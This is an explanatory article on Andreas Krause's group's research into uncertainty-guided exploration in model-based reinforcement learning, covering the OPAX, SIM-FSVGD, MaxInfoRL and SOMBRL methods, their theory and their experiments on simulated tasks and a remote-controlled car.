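# Andreas Krause's work on information-driven exploration and sim-to-real transfer in model-based reinforcement learning

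## Learning a model of a system, and knowing what the model does not know

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent first learns a dynamics model, which predicts a system's next state from its current state and the agent's action. It then plans with this model or uses it to train a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. This usually takes far fewer trials than learning without a model, which matters a great deal for robots. But a model learned from little data is wrong in many places, and if the agent cannot tell where, it will act on the errors.

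Andreas Krause, a professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, finished a doctoral thesis on optimal information gathering at Carnegie Mellon University in 2008 and has continued to study which data a learner should collect. In *Mastermind of active machine learning*, a 2021 profile by the ETH Board, Krause observes that people learn complex tasks very efficiently and adds, "I'm keen to understand how we can enable machines to learn with similar efficiency." In the talk abstract *Safe and Efficient Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Krause proposes using the uncertainty in the dynamics model to guide exploration, and drawing prior knowledge from related tasks and simulations, so that systems can learn safely and efficiently while they interact with the real world.

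Much of this work appears in four papers co-authored by Bhavya Sukhija, a doctoral researcher under Krause and the roboticist Stelian Coros. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023), written with Cansu Sancaktar and Sebastian Blaes of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, among others, introduced OPAX, which explores purely to learn the dynamics. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference* (Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), whose joint first authors are Jonas Rothfuss, Sukhija and Lenart Treven, presented SIM-FSVGD, which feeds a simulator's predictions into the learned model as prior knowledge. The other two papers were co-authored by Pieter Abbeel and Carmelo Sferrazza, who hosted Sukhija at Berkeley in the second half of 2024, according to Sukhija's web page. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024)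 added an exploration bonus to standard learners that do not plan with a model, and *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) added one to learners that plan with a model.

### The setting

All four papers start from a system that moves in discrete time steps:

$$x_{k+1} = f^*(x_k, u_k) + w_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action (engineers say control input), and $w_k$ is random noise. For the remote-controlled car in two of the papers, the physical state consists of position, orientation and velocities, and the action consists of steering and throttle. The function $f^*$ is the true dynamics, which are fixed and unknown to the agent.

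Learning mostly proceeds in episodes. In episode $n$, the agent runs a fixed policy $\pi_n$ on the real system for $T$ steps. It then stores every transition (state, action, next state), refits its dynamics model to all the data so far, and chooses the next policy. This is harder than ordinary curve fitting because the agent cannot query $f^*$ at a point of its choice and can only record the transitions that a policy produces. To learn how a car behaves in a sideways slide, for example, the agent must make the car slide, and it must plan this with a model fitted to data that contains no slides.

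In a simulated game, exploration mostly takes computing time. In the real world, as Krause (2020) put it in *Safe and Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, it is expensive and possibly dangerous because it means trying actions with unknown consequences. In the MaxInfoRL paper, Sukhija and colleagues note that the most widely applied algorithms need hundreds of hours of interaction. A simulator can run faster than real time and in many copies at once, but a single car that takes thirty commands a second produces only 108,000 transitions in an hour of driving, and somebody has to charge it and carry it back to the start.

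### Why random and greedy exploration fall short

The simplest way to explore is to add randomness. An ε-greedy agent picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. In Boltzmann exploration, a smoother version, the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its estimated value. Neither method accounts for what the agent has yet to learn, so the agent is equally likely to choose an action it has tried a thousand times and one it has never tried if their estimated values are equal.

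Random actions also tend to cancel out. A walker who steps left or right on the toss of a coin is typically about ten steps from the start after a hundred tosses. Many control problems need a long run of coordinated actions. In MountainCar, a standard test problem, an underpowered car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. In the OPAX experiments, Sukhija and colleagues found that an agent exploring at random failed to solve MountainCar. On a simulated pendulum, the random agent reduced the uncertainty of its model more slowly than every agent that explored deliberately.

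Greedy planning goes to the other extreme. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under its current model, with no bonus for learning:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \mu_n)$$

where $\mu_n$ is the model's best estimate of the dynamics and $J(\pi, \mu_n)$ the total reward that policy $\pi$ would collect if that estimate were exact. One trouble with this is that a planner searches hard for high predicted reward, and some of the highest predictions are simply mistakes. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a chapter of their textbook, Krause and Jonas Hübotter call this the key pitfall of planning with a single estimate, and point out that small errors compound over a long horizon. The usual remedy is to average the reward over many models that fit the data. That makes the agent less gullible. It still gives the agent little reason to go and look at anything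 new.

The other problem arises when actions are penalized. Suppose a robot receives a reward only at a distant goal it has never reached, and a small penalty for every movement. Its model has no record of the reward, so every plan that involves moving has a negative predicted score, while standing still scores zero. A greedy planner therefore chooses to stand still. The new data show only that a robot that does nothing stays where it is, so the model learns nothing about the goal and the next episode goes the same way. Krause and Hübotter write that in such settings, learners that explore too little "learn not to act at all".

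This has happened in experiments. In the SOMBRL paper, Sukhija and colleagues added a penalty for large actions to two simulated tasks, and Dreamer, a well-known model-based agent that ignores model uncertainty when planning, failed at both. On the real car, a greedy learner with a sparse reward stayed at the starting position in four attempts out of five. Still, greedy planning is often good enough. When the reward rises steadily on the way to the goal, almost any action gives the agent useful feedback. In the simulated car experiments with that kind of reward, the greedy learner did about as well as the exploring one.

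Thompson sampling and optimistic exploration are more principled strategies. Thompson sampling draws one model at random from those still consistent with the data and plans as though it were true. Optimistic exploration chooses the policy that would do best under the most favourable plausible model. With either strategy, the agent needs both a prediction and an estimate of which other predictions remain plausible.

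### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the agent lacks data or because the system itself is random. The first kind, epistemic uncertainty, shrinks as the agent collects data, while the second, aleatoric noise, does not. If a car has never driven on gravel, the uncertainty about how it will handle there is epistemic, and a few runs will reduce it. The wheels will still slip a little differently on each run, and that variation is noise. The papers write $\sigma_n$ for the epistemic uncertainty after $n$ episodes and $\sigma$ for the size of the noise. An agent that explores where $\sigma_n is high has to keep the two apart, or it will keep returning to the gravel because of noise that more data can't remove.

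A Gaussian process does this exactly. It is a probability distribution over functions that gives a prediction and an error bar at every input. The user supplies a kernel $k(z, z')$, a function that states how strongly the outputs at two inputs $z$ and $z'$ go together, where an input is a pair of state and action. After the data arrive, the epistemic variance at a point $z$ is

$$\sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_n(z)^\top (K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_n(z)$$

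The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is the part of it that the data explain. Here $k_n(z)$ lists the kernel values between $z$ and each observed input, and $K_n$ contains the kernel values among the observed inputs. The formula does not include the observed outcomes, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, the variance depends only on *where* the agent has made observations. The agent can therefore work out in advance how much a visit to some region would shrink its uncertainty there.

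Exact Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets, and the group mostly uses neural networks for high-dimensional problems. A common method is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data from different random starting weights and compare their predictions. The networks should agree where data is plentiful but may differ elsewhere, so their disagreement serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. If each network also predicts a noise level, the average of those levels estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if three networks predict a next velocity of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, each with a noise variance of 0.04, the variance between the predictions is about 0.007, so most of the uncertainty is noise. If they predict 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 with the same noise, the variance between them is about 0.43, so most of the uncertainty is epistemic and the agent has reason to investigate.

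### What calibration demands

Error bars are only useful if they are honest. The proofs for OPAX rest on a strong version of this. A model is calibrated in the sense of Sukhija and colleagues if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\mu_{n,j}(z) - f_j^*(z)| \le \beta_n(\delta)\, \sigma_{n,j}(z)$$

for every input $z$, every coordinate $j$ of the state and every episode $n$ at once. The factor $\beta_n(\delta)$ sets how many multiples of $\sigma_n$ the error bar spans. The demand is severe because of "at once": a model whose bars are right 95% of the time on average can still break it, if its misses cluster in a corner of the state space that the agent has yet to visit.

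For Gaussian processes, a suitable $\beta_n$ provably exists if each coordinate of $f^*$ belongs to the class of functions that the kernel describes and has a norm, roughly a measure of its complexity, below a known bound. A user still has to pick a kernel that suits the system.

No comparable theorem covers the neural networks in these papers, so their calibration is an assumption. Networks with the same architecture and training data can all make the same error when they extrapolate, and the small disagreement among them would then understate that error. The error bars can be rescaled using held-out data, and the OPAX paper reports that this works very well in practice. But exploration depends on the error bars in regions the agent has not visited, which held-out data does not cover. An overconfident ensemble is especially harmful there, because it gives the agent no incentive to visit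 the regions where its model is wrong.

### Information gain

With honest error bars, an agent can put a number on what an observation would teach it. Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the dynamics from making an observation. Formally it is the mutual information between the unknown function and the observation $y$:

$$I(f^*; y) = H(y) - H(y \mid f^*)$$

$H$ stands for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of outcomes the agent expects now, from ignorance and noise together. The second is the spread that would remain if it knew $f^*$ perfectly, which is noise alone. For a single number with Gaussian uncertainty, the variances behind the two terms are $\sigma_n^2 + \sigma^2$ and $\sigma^2$. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, and the constants cancel, which leaves

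$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the variance at a point is 1 before any data and the noise variance is 0.01, the first observation there yields ½ ln 101 ≈ 2.31 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). By the Gaussian process formula, the epistemic variance then drops from 1 to about 0.0099, so a second observation of the same point yields only about 0.34 nats, and a third about 0.20. A better second choice would be a neighbouring point whose kernel value with the first is 0.9, which would yield about 1.52 nats. A point unrelated to the first would still yield the full 2.31.

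Noise also lowers the value of an observation. With a noise variance of 1 instead of 0.01, the first look at the same point yields only 0.35 nats. By contrast, a bonus for prediction error would stay high at a noisy point however often the agent went there, because the noise never becomes predictable. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), working independently at the Alan Turing Institute, proved in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that bonuses based on epistemic uncertainty fall to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain.

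The exact gain is harder to compute for a whole trajectory, because each observation changes how much information the others add. The OPAX paper therefore sums the one-step formula over all time steps and state coordinates, with the uncertainty held at its value before the episode, and proves that this sum is an upper bound on the true gain. The bound can be loose: for three visits to the point in the example, it is 6.92 nats, while the true gain is 2.85. It is still a sensible target, because it is easy to compute and the true gain goes to zero whenever the bound does.

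OPAX and MaxInfoRL use this bound as an intrinsic reward, a bonus for visiting uncertain states, while SOMBRL uses the size of $\sigma_n$ directly. SIM-FSVGD has no bonus of its own and instead works on the model's predictions and error bars. The methods also differ in how they use the learned model, whether they pursue an extrinsic reward (the score for a task) while learning, and where they were tested.

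| Method | Year | Plans or trains its policy with the learned model | Uses a task reward while learning | Ran on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPAX | 2023 | Yes | No | No, simulation only |
| SIM-FSVGD | 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, remote-controlled car |
| MaxInfoRL | 2024 | No, the model only supplies the bonus | Yes | No, simulation only |
| SOMBRL | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, remote-controlled car |

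## Exploring only to learn the dynamics: OPAX

A simulated cheetah that learns to run forward collects its data while running forward, so its dynamics model is accurate there and poor elsewhere. It then needs new data to run backward. In OPAX (Optimistic Active eXploration), the agent instead learns without a task, spending all its episodes gathering data about the dynamics. Afterwards, a user can supply any reward function and plan for it with the learned model. This is called zero-shot planning because the new task requires no further data.

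The agent can only learn about states it can reach, so Sukhija and colleagues define the goal on the reachable set, which contains every state-action pair that some allowed policy could visit within the $T$ steps of an episode. If a pendulum's motor is too weak to produce a certain speed in that time, the agent will never collect data at that speed, and its model may stay wrong there.

### From information gain to a reward

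Ideally, the agent would choose the policies for all its episodes together so as to maximize the total information gain. That is a hard planning problem even when the dynamics are known. OPAX instead proceeds greedily, and in each episode looks for the policy whose trajectory would yield the most information given the data so far. It scores each trajectory by the upper bound introduced earlier, the one-step gains added up:

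$$I(f^*_\tau; y_\tau \mid \mathcal{D}_{1:n-1}) \le \sum_{j=1}^{d_x} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \tfrac{1}{2} \ln\left(1 + \sigma_{n-1,j}(z_t)^2 / \sigma^2\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $\mathcal{D}_{1:n-1}$ the data from earlier episodes, $z_t$ the state and action at step $t$, and $d_x$ the number of state coordinates. The proof first bounds the entropy of the observations by that of a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, since a Gaussian has the largest entropy for a given covariance. The Gaussian's entropy depends on the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, which by Hadamard's inequality is at most the product of the diagonal entries. This second bound ignores the correlations between observations, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per step and coordinate.

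Each term now depends only on the current state and action, as an ordinary reward does, so standard planning methods can maximize the sum. But discarding the correlations also means that the agent earns the full reward every time it returns to the same uncertain point within an episode. The reward there falls only after the episode, when the agent refits its model.

The logarithm itself matters little in OPAX's reward. Earlier curiosity methods rewarded the disagreement of an ensemble directly, and Sukhija and colleagues proved that this reward and OPAX's stay within constant factors of each other. In their tests, OPAX performed about as well without the logarithm. The logarithmic form is more useful when some regions are noisier than others, because it measures epistemic uncertainty relative to the noise at each point.

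### Planning with a model that is still wrong

To find the policy with the highest reward, the agent would need to know where each policy leads, which depends on the unknown $f^*$. It could plan with the mean prediction $\mu_{n-1}$ instead, but if the model wrongly predicts that a pendulum can't swing above a certain height, the planner will find no route to the unexplored region above.

OPAX takes its answer from H-UCRL, an algorithm for learning a single task that Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) introduced in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*. Optimistic exploration requires a search over policies and over all plausible models at once, and searching over a set of functions is intractable in general. Their idea was to write every plausible model as the mean prediction plus some fraction of the error bar, and to let the planner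 choose the fraction as if it were another action. In OPAX, the imagined next state is

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \mu_{n-1}(\hat{x}_t, \pi(\hat{x}_t)) + \beta_{n-1}\, \sigma_{n-1}(\hat{x}_t, \pi(\hat{x}_t))\, \eta(\hat{x}_t) + w_t$$

where each coordinate of $\eta$ lies between −1 and 1. If the mean prediction for the next velocity is 1.0, with $\sigma_{n-1} = 0.2$ and $\beta_{n-1} = 2$, then the planner can set the imagined velocity anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4, before noise. It picks the value from which it can collect the most information later. Curi and colleagues call $\eta$ a hallucinated control, because the planner pretends to steer something it merely doesn't know. On the real system, the agent runs only the policy $\pi$.

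H-UCRL uses the same technique to maximize an ordinary task reward. Curi and colleagues tested it on a pendulum swing-up task with a sparse reward. Without a penalty on actions, every method they compared solved the task. As the penalty rose, the other methods got stuck with the pendulum hanging down, while H-UCRL still swung it up reliably.

With this device, the model's error bars need to be right only for one step ahead, not for whole trajectories. But the planner must search over $d_u + d_x$ control dimensions, where $d_u$ is the number of real ones. For a robot arm with 4 action dimensions and 58 state coordinates, the total is 62. In the SOMBRL paper, Sukhija and colleagues timed H-UCRL against a planner that uses an uncertainty bonus and no $\eta$. H-UCRL took about 90 minutes on a pendulum task, compared with 30 for the other planner, and about 32 minutes on MountainCar, compared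 with 14.

The argument for convergence also relies on optimism. If the model is calibrated, the true dynamics are among the plausible models, so the best planned score is at least as high as the score that the best exploration policy would achieve under the true dynamics. The real run may score lower than planned, but the shortfall is at most proportional to the model's uncertainty along the path the agent took. So when a run falls well short of the plan, the agent has collected data from states where the model was uncertain.

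### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns Gaussian process models. With probability at least $1-\delta$, after any number of episodes $N$,

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\tau^\pi}\left[\max_{z \in \tau^\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{d_x} \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_{N,j}^2(z)\right] \le \mathcal{O}\left(\beta_N T^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{\gamma_N}{N}}\right)$$

The left side is the largest uncertainty that any policy could still expect to encounter in an episode. On the right, $\gamma_N$ is the most information that $N$ episodes of data could provide about functions of the kind the kernel describes. If $\gamma_N$ grows slowly, the agent soon has little left to learn. For the linear kernel and the very smooth RBF kernel, it grows only as a power of $\log N$, so the uncertainty converges to zero at every reachable point.

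The result rests on several assumptions:

- The true dynamics must have a bounded norm under the kernel, as calibration already requires.
- The noise must be independent from step to step and Gaussian, with a known variance.
- The planner must find the exact maximum over $\pi$ and $\eta$, although the problem is generally non-convex and practical planners only approximate the solution.
- The guarantee covers only what the allowed policies can reach within $T$ steps.

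The assumption of Gaussian noise matters because two Gaussian distributions with nearby means overlap heavily, so a small error in the predicted next state changes the expected future reward only slightly. For the broader class of sub-Gaussian noise, which includes any bounded zero-mean noise, Sukhija and colleagues had to compare trajectories that start from slightly different states. Such trajectories can diverge exponentially, even in linear systems. The factor $\beta_N$ then becomes $\beta_N^T$, which is about a million for $\beta_N = 2$ and a horizon of only 20 steps.

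Even in the Gaussian case, the bound is a poor guide to how many episodes to plan. Since $\beta_N$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\gamma_N}$, the right side scales as $\gamma_N/\sqrt{N}$. With an RBF kernel, three state coordinates and one action, this is $\log^5(N)/\sqrt{N}$, which rises until $N$ reaches about 22,000 before falling. For the rougher Matérn kernels, the bound goes to zero only if the dynamics are smooth enough for the number of dimensions. With the common smoothness of 5/2, the state and action together must have fewer than five coordinates.

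Sukhija and colleagues also proved a result about tasks that a user sets later. If the costs are bounded, a policy planned against the worst plausible model becomes nearly optimal on the true system as exploration continues. The gap to optimal performance shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes sixteen times as many episodes, ignoring slower-growing factors. In their experiments they planned with the mean model instead, which this guarantee does not cover. There is also no proof of convergence for neural networks. The general theorem for Bayesian models contains a complexity term, and bounding that term in the worst case is an open problem.

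### The simulated experiments

Sukhija and colleagues compared OPAX with random actions and with two other active explorers. The two explorers used the same information reward as OPAX, but one planned with the model's mean prediction and the other with trajectories sampled from the model. Comparing OPAX with these two isolates the effect of its optimistic planner. They also trained H-UCRL, which explores for one task at a time. They ran each method with 10 random seeds on Pendulum, MountainCar, Reacher (a two-jointed arm), Swimmer and Cheetah. Most of the models were ensembles of five to seven neural networks, and the error-bar factor $\beta$ was fixed at 1 or 2 instead of growing as it does in the theory.

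After every few episodes, they used the learned model to plan for test tasks. All the active explorers did considerably better than random actions. OPAX matched H-UCRL on the tasks H-UCRL had trained for. On tasks new to H-UCRL, such as running backward or swimming away from a target, OPAX and the other active explorers did much better than H-UCRL. This is good evidence for exploring without a task if the tasks are going to change, but it is little evidence about whether optimism helps, since the explorers without it also beat H-UCRL on the new tasks.

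The hardest test was a simulated Fetch robot arm with four loose blocks. The state has 58 coordinates, 10 for the robot and 12 for each block. The agent explored freely, and the researchers then used its model to plan three tasks: picking up and placing blocks, throwing them, and flipping them. One competing method, CEE-US, rewards disagreement between the trajectories that different networks predict. It comes from *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (2022) by Sancaktar, Blaes and Georg Martius. OPAX was on par with the best of the other methods on all three tasks, over three seeds.

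Neither OPAX nor CEE-US ran in its full form here. OPAX used a heuristic in which the planner picks, at each step, which network in the ensemble to use for the prediction, so there was no continuous $\eta$. CEE-US normally uses graph neural networks, which represent the blocks as separate objects, but Sukhija and colleagues gave every method the same plain networks to save computing time. This makes the comparison of exploration strategies fair, but it doesn't show that OPAX equals CEE-US at its best, because CEE-US had done better with the graph networks. The simulation also had no noise, so it couldn't test what the researchers see as the main weakness of CEE-US, that noise alone can make predicted trajectories diverge.

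### Is optimism necessary?

Sukhija and colleagues describe OPAX's optimistic planner as crucial to the theoretical guarantees, but their experiments gave it only modest support. On the Pendulum with a Gaussian process, the setting closest to the theorem, all the active explorers reduced the uncertainty well. With ensembles, OPAX reduced it slightly further and slightly faster than the others.

Two years later, the group proved that optimism could be dropped. In an appendix to the SOMBRL paper, Sukhija and colleagues analyse an agent that plans with the mean model and has the size of $\sigma_n$ as its only reward. Under similar assumptions, again with Gaussian noise and exact planning, they show that

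$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \sigma_N(x_t, \pi(x_t)) \rVert\right] \le \mathcal{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma_N^3}{N}}\right)$$

where $\Gamma_N$ is the same kind of quantity as $\gamma_N$. They conclude that optimistic exploration is "not necessary for this setting".

The reason is that this agent's reward also measures how wrong its plans can be. Planning with the mean misjudges a policy's total uncertainty by at most a multiple of that uncertainty. So if a policy would encounter a lot of uncertainty on the real system, the mean model must also predict a substantial amount for it. An ordinary task reward has no such guarantee, because a model can predict zero reward along a path that actually leads to the goal.

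The OPAX bound limits a variance and the newer bound limits a sum of standard deviations, so they are not directly comparable, but each can be converted into the other's terms. The table omits constants and the horizon, and uses $\gamma$ for the information quantity in both bounds.

| Planner | Bound on the largest variance | Bound on the largest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (OPAX) | $\gamma/\sqrt{N}$ | $\sqrt{\gamma}/N^{1/4}$ |
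| Mean model | $\gamma^{3/2}/\sqrt{N}$ | $\gamma^{3/2}/\sqrt{N}$ |

OPAX has a tighter bound on the variance than the mean planner, by a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma}$. For the standard deviation, which sets the width of the error bars, the mean planner's bound falls faster and becomes smaller than OPAX's once $N$ exceeds $\gamma^4$. The mean planner's bound also grows faster with the episode length $T$, at about $T^3$ compared with $T^{3/2}$ for OPAX. Because these are upper bounds from two different proofs, they don't show which planner learns faster in practice. However, they remove the main theoretical reason for using the extra $d_x$ controls when the only aim is to learn the dynamics.

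Caron and colleagues prove that such bonuses fade, assuming a Bayesian model whose beliefs concentrate on the truth as data accumulates. If the agent also has a task reward, the bonus therefore stops distorting it in the long run. For Gaussian processes with a Matérn kernel, they give a rate of $n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$ after $n$ transitions, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\alpha$ the smoothness of the dynamics. With $d = 4$ and $\alpha = 2$, the rate is $n^{-1/4}$.

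This rate applies to passive sampling, in which the agent does not choose its data, so Caron and colleagues show that the bonus fades once the agent has enough data of the right kind. The OPAX theorem shows, for a narrower class of models, that an agent pursuing the bonus will collect such data.

Both papers claim to fill a gap in the theory. Caron and colleagues write in their abstract that approaches based on information gain "previously lacked theoretical grounding", which is too sweeping, because the OPAX theorem dates from 2023. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge earlier guarantees for linear systems and a few other restricted classes, and claim only to be the first, to their knowledge, to prove convergence for a rich class of nonlinear systems.

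## Exploring while pursuing a task: MaxInfoRL and SOMBRL

An OPAX agent can spend every episode gathering data because it has no task. An agent with a task also has to earn reward, and it gives some up each time it heads for unfamiliar states. The simplest compromise is to add the two kinds of reward, with a weight λ on the bonus:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{extrinsic}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

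No single λ works for every task. Suppose an agent can either stay at a spot that earns 1 point per step or explore a region where the bonus is 0.5. With λ = 1 it stays, and with λ = 3 it explores. If the task is rescaled so that the spot earns 10 points, the agent with λ = 3 stays too, although the system itself hasn't changed. The right weight also depends on how hard the reward is to find. A large bonus distracts the agent from an easy task, but with a small bonus the agent may never explore enough to find the reward in a hard one.

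Another strategy is to explore first and pursue the task afterwards. The user then has to guess how long to explore, and an agent that has settled on the wrong option by the end of that phase will keep choosing it. Sukhija and colleagues point out in the MaxInfoRL paper that this strategy does not achieve sublinear regret even in very simple learning problems.

### MaxInfoRL: a bonus for model-free learners

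MaxInfoRL is a model-free method. Its agent trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and reward, but uses them only to compute the bonus, not to plan or generate training data.

Most of the experiments build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used model-free algorithm. SAC trains a critic, a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It also trains a policy that follows Boltzmann exploration, so the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. The temperature α sets how random the policy is. MaxInfoRL adds the information gain to the exponent:

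$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha} + I(s,a)\right)$$

Suppose two actions have equal $Q$, but the agent has never tried the first and has tried the second twice. In the earlier Gaussian example, they would yield 2.31 and 0.20 nats of information. Ordinary Boltzmann exploration picks them equally often, while this rule picks the untried action about eight times as often as the other. The critic also counts the bonuses expected at later steps, so the agent will take an uninformative action if it leads somewhere informative.

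The same policy maximizes the expected $Q$ plus α times the joint entropy of the action, the next state and the reward. Plain SAC rewards only variety in actions, while MaxInfoRL also rewards outcomes the agent cannot yet predict.

In practice, randomness and information gain differ in scale, so Sukhija and colleagues give each its own temperature. In each state, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s,a) - \alpha_1 \log \pi(a \mid s) + \alpha_2 I_u(s,a)\right]$$

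where $I_u$ is the upper bound on the information gain that OPAX also uses. Setting $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives back SAC.

SAC tunes $\alpha_1$ automatically, raising it whenever the policy's entropy falls below a fixed target. A fixed target would not work for information, because the amount available depends on the model and shrinks as data comes in. MaxInfoRL therefore compares the policy with a slowly updated copy of itself. If the copy's actions would yield 0.8 nats on average and the current policy's only 0.5, the algorithm raises $\alpha_2$. If the current policy's actions would yield more than the copy's, it lowers $\alpha_2$. This removes the need to guess an absolute amount of exploration, but because the copy follows the policy, a policy whose exploration declines slowly enough will barely trigger a correction.

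### What the MaxInfoRL theorems cover

The first theorem is that the modified updates converge, as SAC's do, if the rewards and bonuses are bounded. They converge to the best policy for the task reward and bonuses combined, which may not be the best policy for the task. The proof also assumes that the bonuses are fixed, but in practice they change as the ensemble learns.

The second theorem gives sublinear regret, but only for bandits, problems in which the agent picks one option per round, sees a noisy reward, and has no states to move through. It also covers a different variant of the method, in which the agent picks the option it is most uncertain about with probability $\epsilon_t$ and otherwise the one with the highest estimated reward. The schedule with the best rate among those the theorem allows is $\epsilon_t = t^{-1/3}$, so the agent explores in about one round in ten by round 1,000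 and one in a hundred by round one million. For smooth kernels, the total regret after $T$ rounds under this schedule grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. Sukhija and colleagues leave the extension to problems with states for future work, and the Boltzmann version they mainly tested has no regret bound.

### MaxInfoRL in simulation

Sukhija and colleagues compared MaxInfoRL with plain SAC and four other SAC-based learners that had exploration bonuses, using five random seeds per method. The tasks came from OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, two standard collections of simulated control problems. MaxInfoRL was the most consistent. The other methods did about as well on some tasks but failed on others.

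The most informative test added a penalty for large actions to Pendulum, CartPole and Walker. SAC struggled, especially on CartPole and Walker. Two learners that used the same kind of information bonus as MaxInfoRL also did poorly. One gave the bonus a fixed weight. The other tuned the weight with an older rule, which requires the policy to earn at least as much task reward as a purely greedy one, and the weight soon fell to zero. This suggests that the weighting caused their failure, rather than the bonus. Two other learners, which explored for the first quarter of the run, did better, but the researchers had chosen the length of that phase by hand. MaxInfoRL did best, and solved the Pendulum task within 10,000 steps.

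On HumanoidBench, a benchmark with a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid robot, MaxInfoRL beat SAC at walking and running but took slightly longer to learn to stand. Standing requires balance but little exploration, so the bonus mostly hindered learning there.

The researchers also added the bonus to DrQv2, a model-free algorithm that learns from camera images. This made it much better at getting a simulated humanoid to stand, walk and run, with the highest returns they knew of for a model-free algorithm in 2024. DrQv2 normally explores by adding random noise to its actions. Without the noise, it struggled on the walking task, but with the bonus in place of the noise, it still outperformed standard DrQv2. The bonus can therefore replace random exploration on that task as well as supplement it.

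Training the ensemble takes extra time. In one implementation, 100,000 steps took 39 minutes instead of 17, and in a faster one they took 7.3 minutes instead of 5.6. The remote-controlled car would need almost an hour to collect that many steps, so the overhead matters more in simulation than it would on hardware.

### SOMBRL: optimism through a bonus

SOMBRL (Scalable and Optimistic Model-Based RL) does plan with the learned model. In each episode, the agent chooses

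$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(x'_t, u_t) + \lambda_n \lVert \sigma_n(x'_t, u_t) \rVert\right], \qquad x'_{t+1} = \mu_n(x'_t, u_t) + w_t$$

The imagined states $x'_t$ follow the mean model, and the uncertainty enters the objective only as a bonus. Planning is greedy when $\lambda_n = 0$ and approaches pure exploration as $\lambda_n$ grows without limit.

The agent never searches for a favourable model, as H-UCRL does, yet Sukhija and colleagues prove that it is still optimistic if $\lambda_n$ is large enough. Write $J(\pi, f)$ for the expected task reward of a policy under dynamics $f$, and $U_n(\pi, f)$ for the total uncertainty $\lVert\sigma_n\rVert$ that it would meet along the way. The argument has four steps:

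1. Compare one policy's reward under the mean model and under the true dynamics by swapping one for the other a single time step at a time. The total difference is then a sum over steps. Each term measures how much the expected future reward changes when the next state comes from $\mu_n$ instead of $f^*$.
2. As in the OPAX proof, Gaussian noise limits this change. It is at most the largest possible future reward times $\lVert f^* - \mu_n \rVert / \sigma$.
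3. If the model is calibrated, $\lVert f^* - \mu_n \rVert$ is at most a known multiple of $\lVert \sigma_n \rVert$.
4. Adding up the steps gives

$$|J(\pi, f^*) - J(\pi, \mu_n)| \le \lambda_n\, U_n(\pi, \mu_n), \qquad \lambda_n = C_{\max}\, T\, \frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta_{n-1}}{\sigma}$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is the larger of the maximum reward per step and a cap on the model's uncertainty.

So the score that the planner maximizes, $J(\pi,\mu_n) + \lambda_n U_n(\pi,\mu_n)$, is never below the policy's true expected reward. This holds for the best policy too. Since the planner picks the policy with the highest score, that score is at least as high as the best expected reward achievable on the real system.

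For example, suppose the mean model predicts a reward of 10 for a familiar route with a total uncertainty of 0.1, and a reward of 4 for an unfamiliar route with an uncertainty of 2. With $\lambda_n = 5$, the scores are 10.5 and 14, so the agent tries the unfamiliar route. If that route earns 3 and its uncertainty falls to 0.2, its score drops to 4 and the agent returns to the familiar route.

### The regret bound and its price

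The reward lost in an episode is at most $(2\lambda_n + \lambda_n^2)\, U_n(\pi_n, f^*)$. As with OPAX, an episode that goes badly therefore brings in informative data. The squared term appears because the agent also computes its bonus with the mean model, which can misjudge how much uncertainty a policy will meet. Summed over $N$ episodes, with Gaussian process models, Gaussian noise and exact planning, the regret satisfies

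$$R_N \le \mathcal{O}\left(\Gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt{N}\right)$$

where $\Gamma_N$ again measures how much there is to learn.

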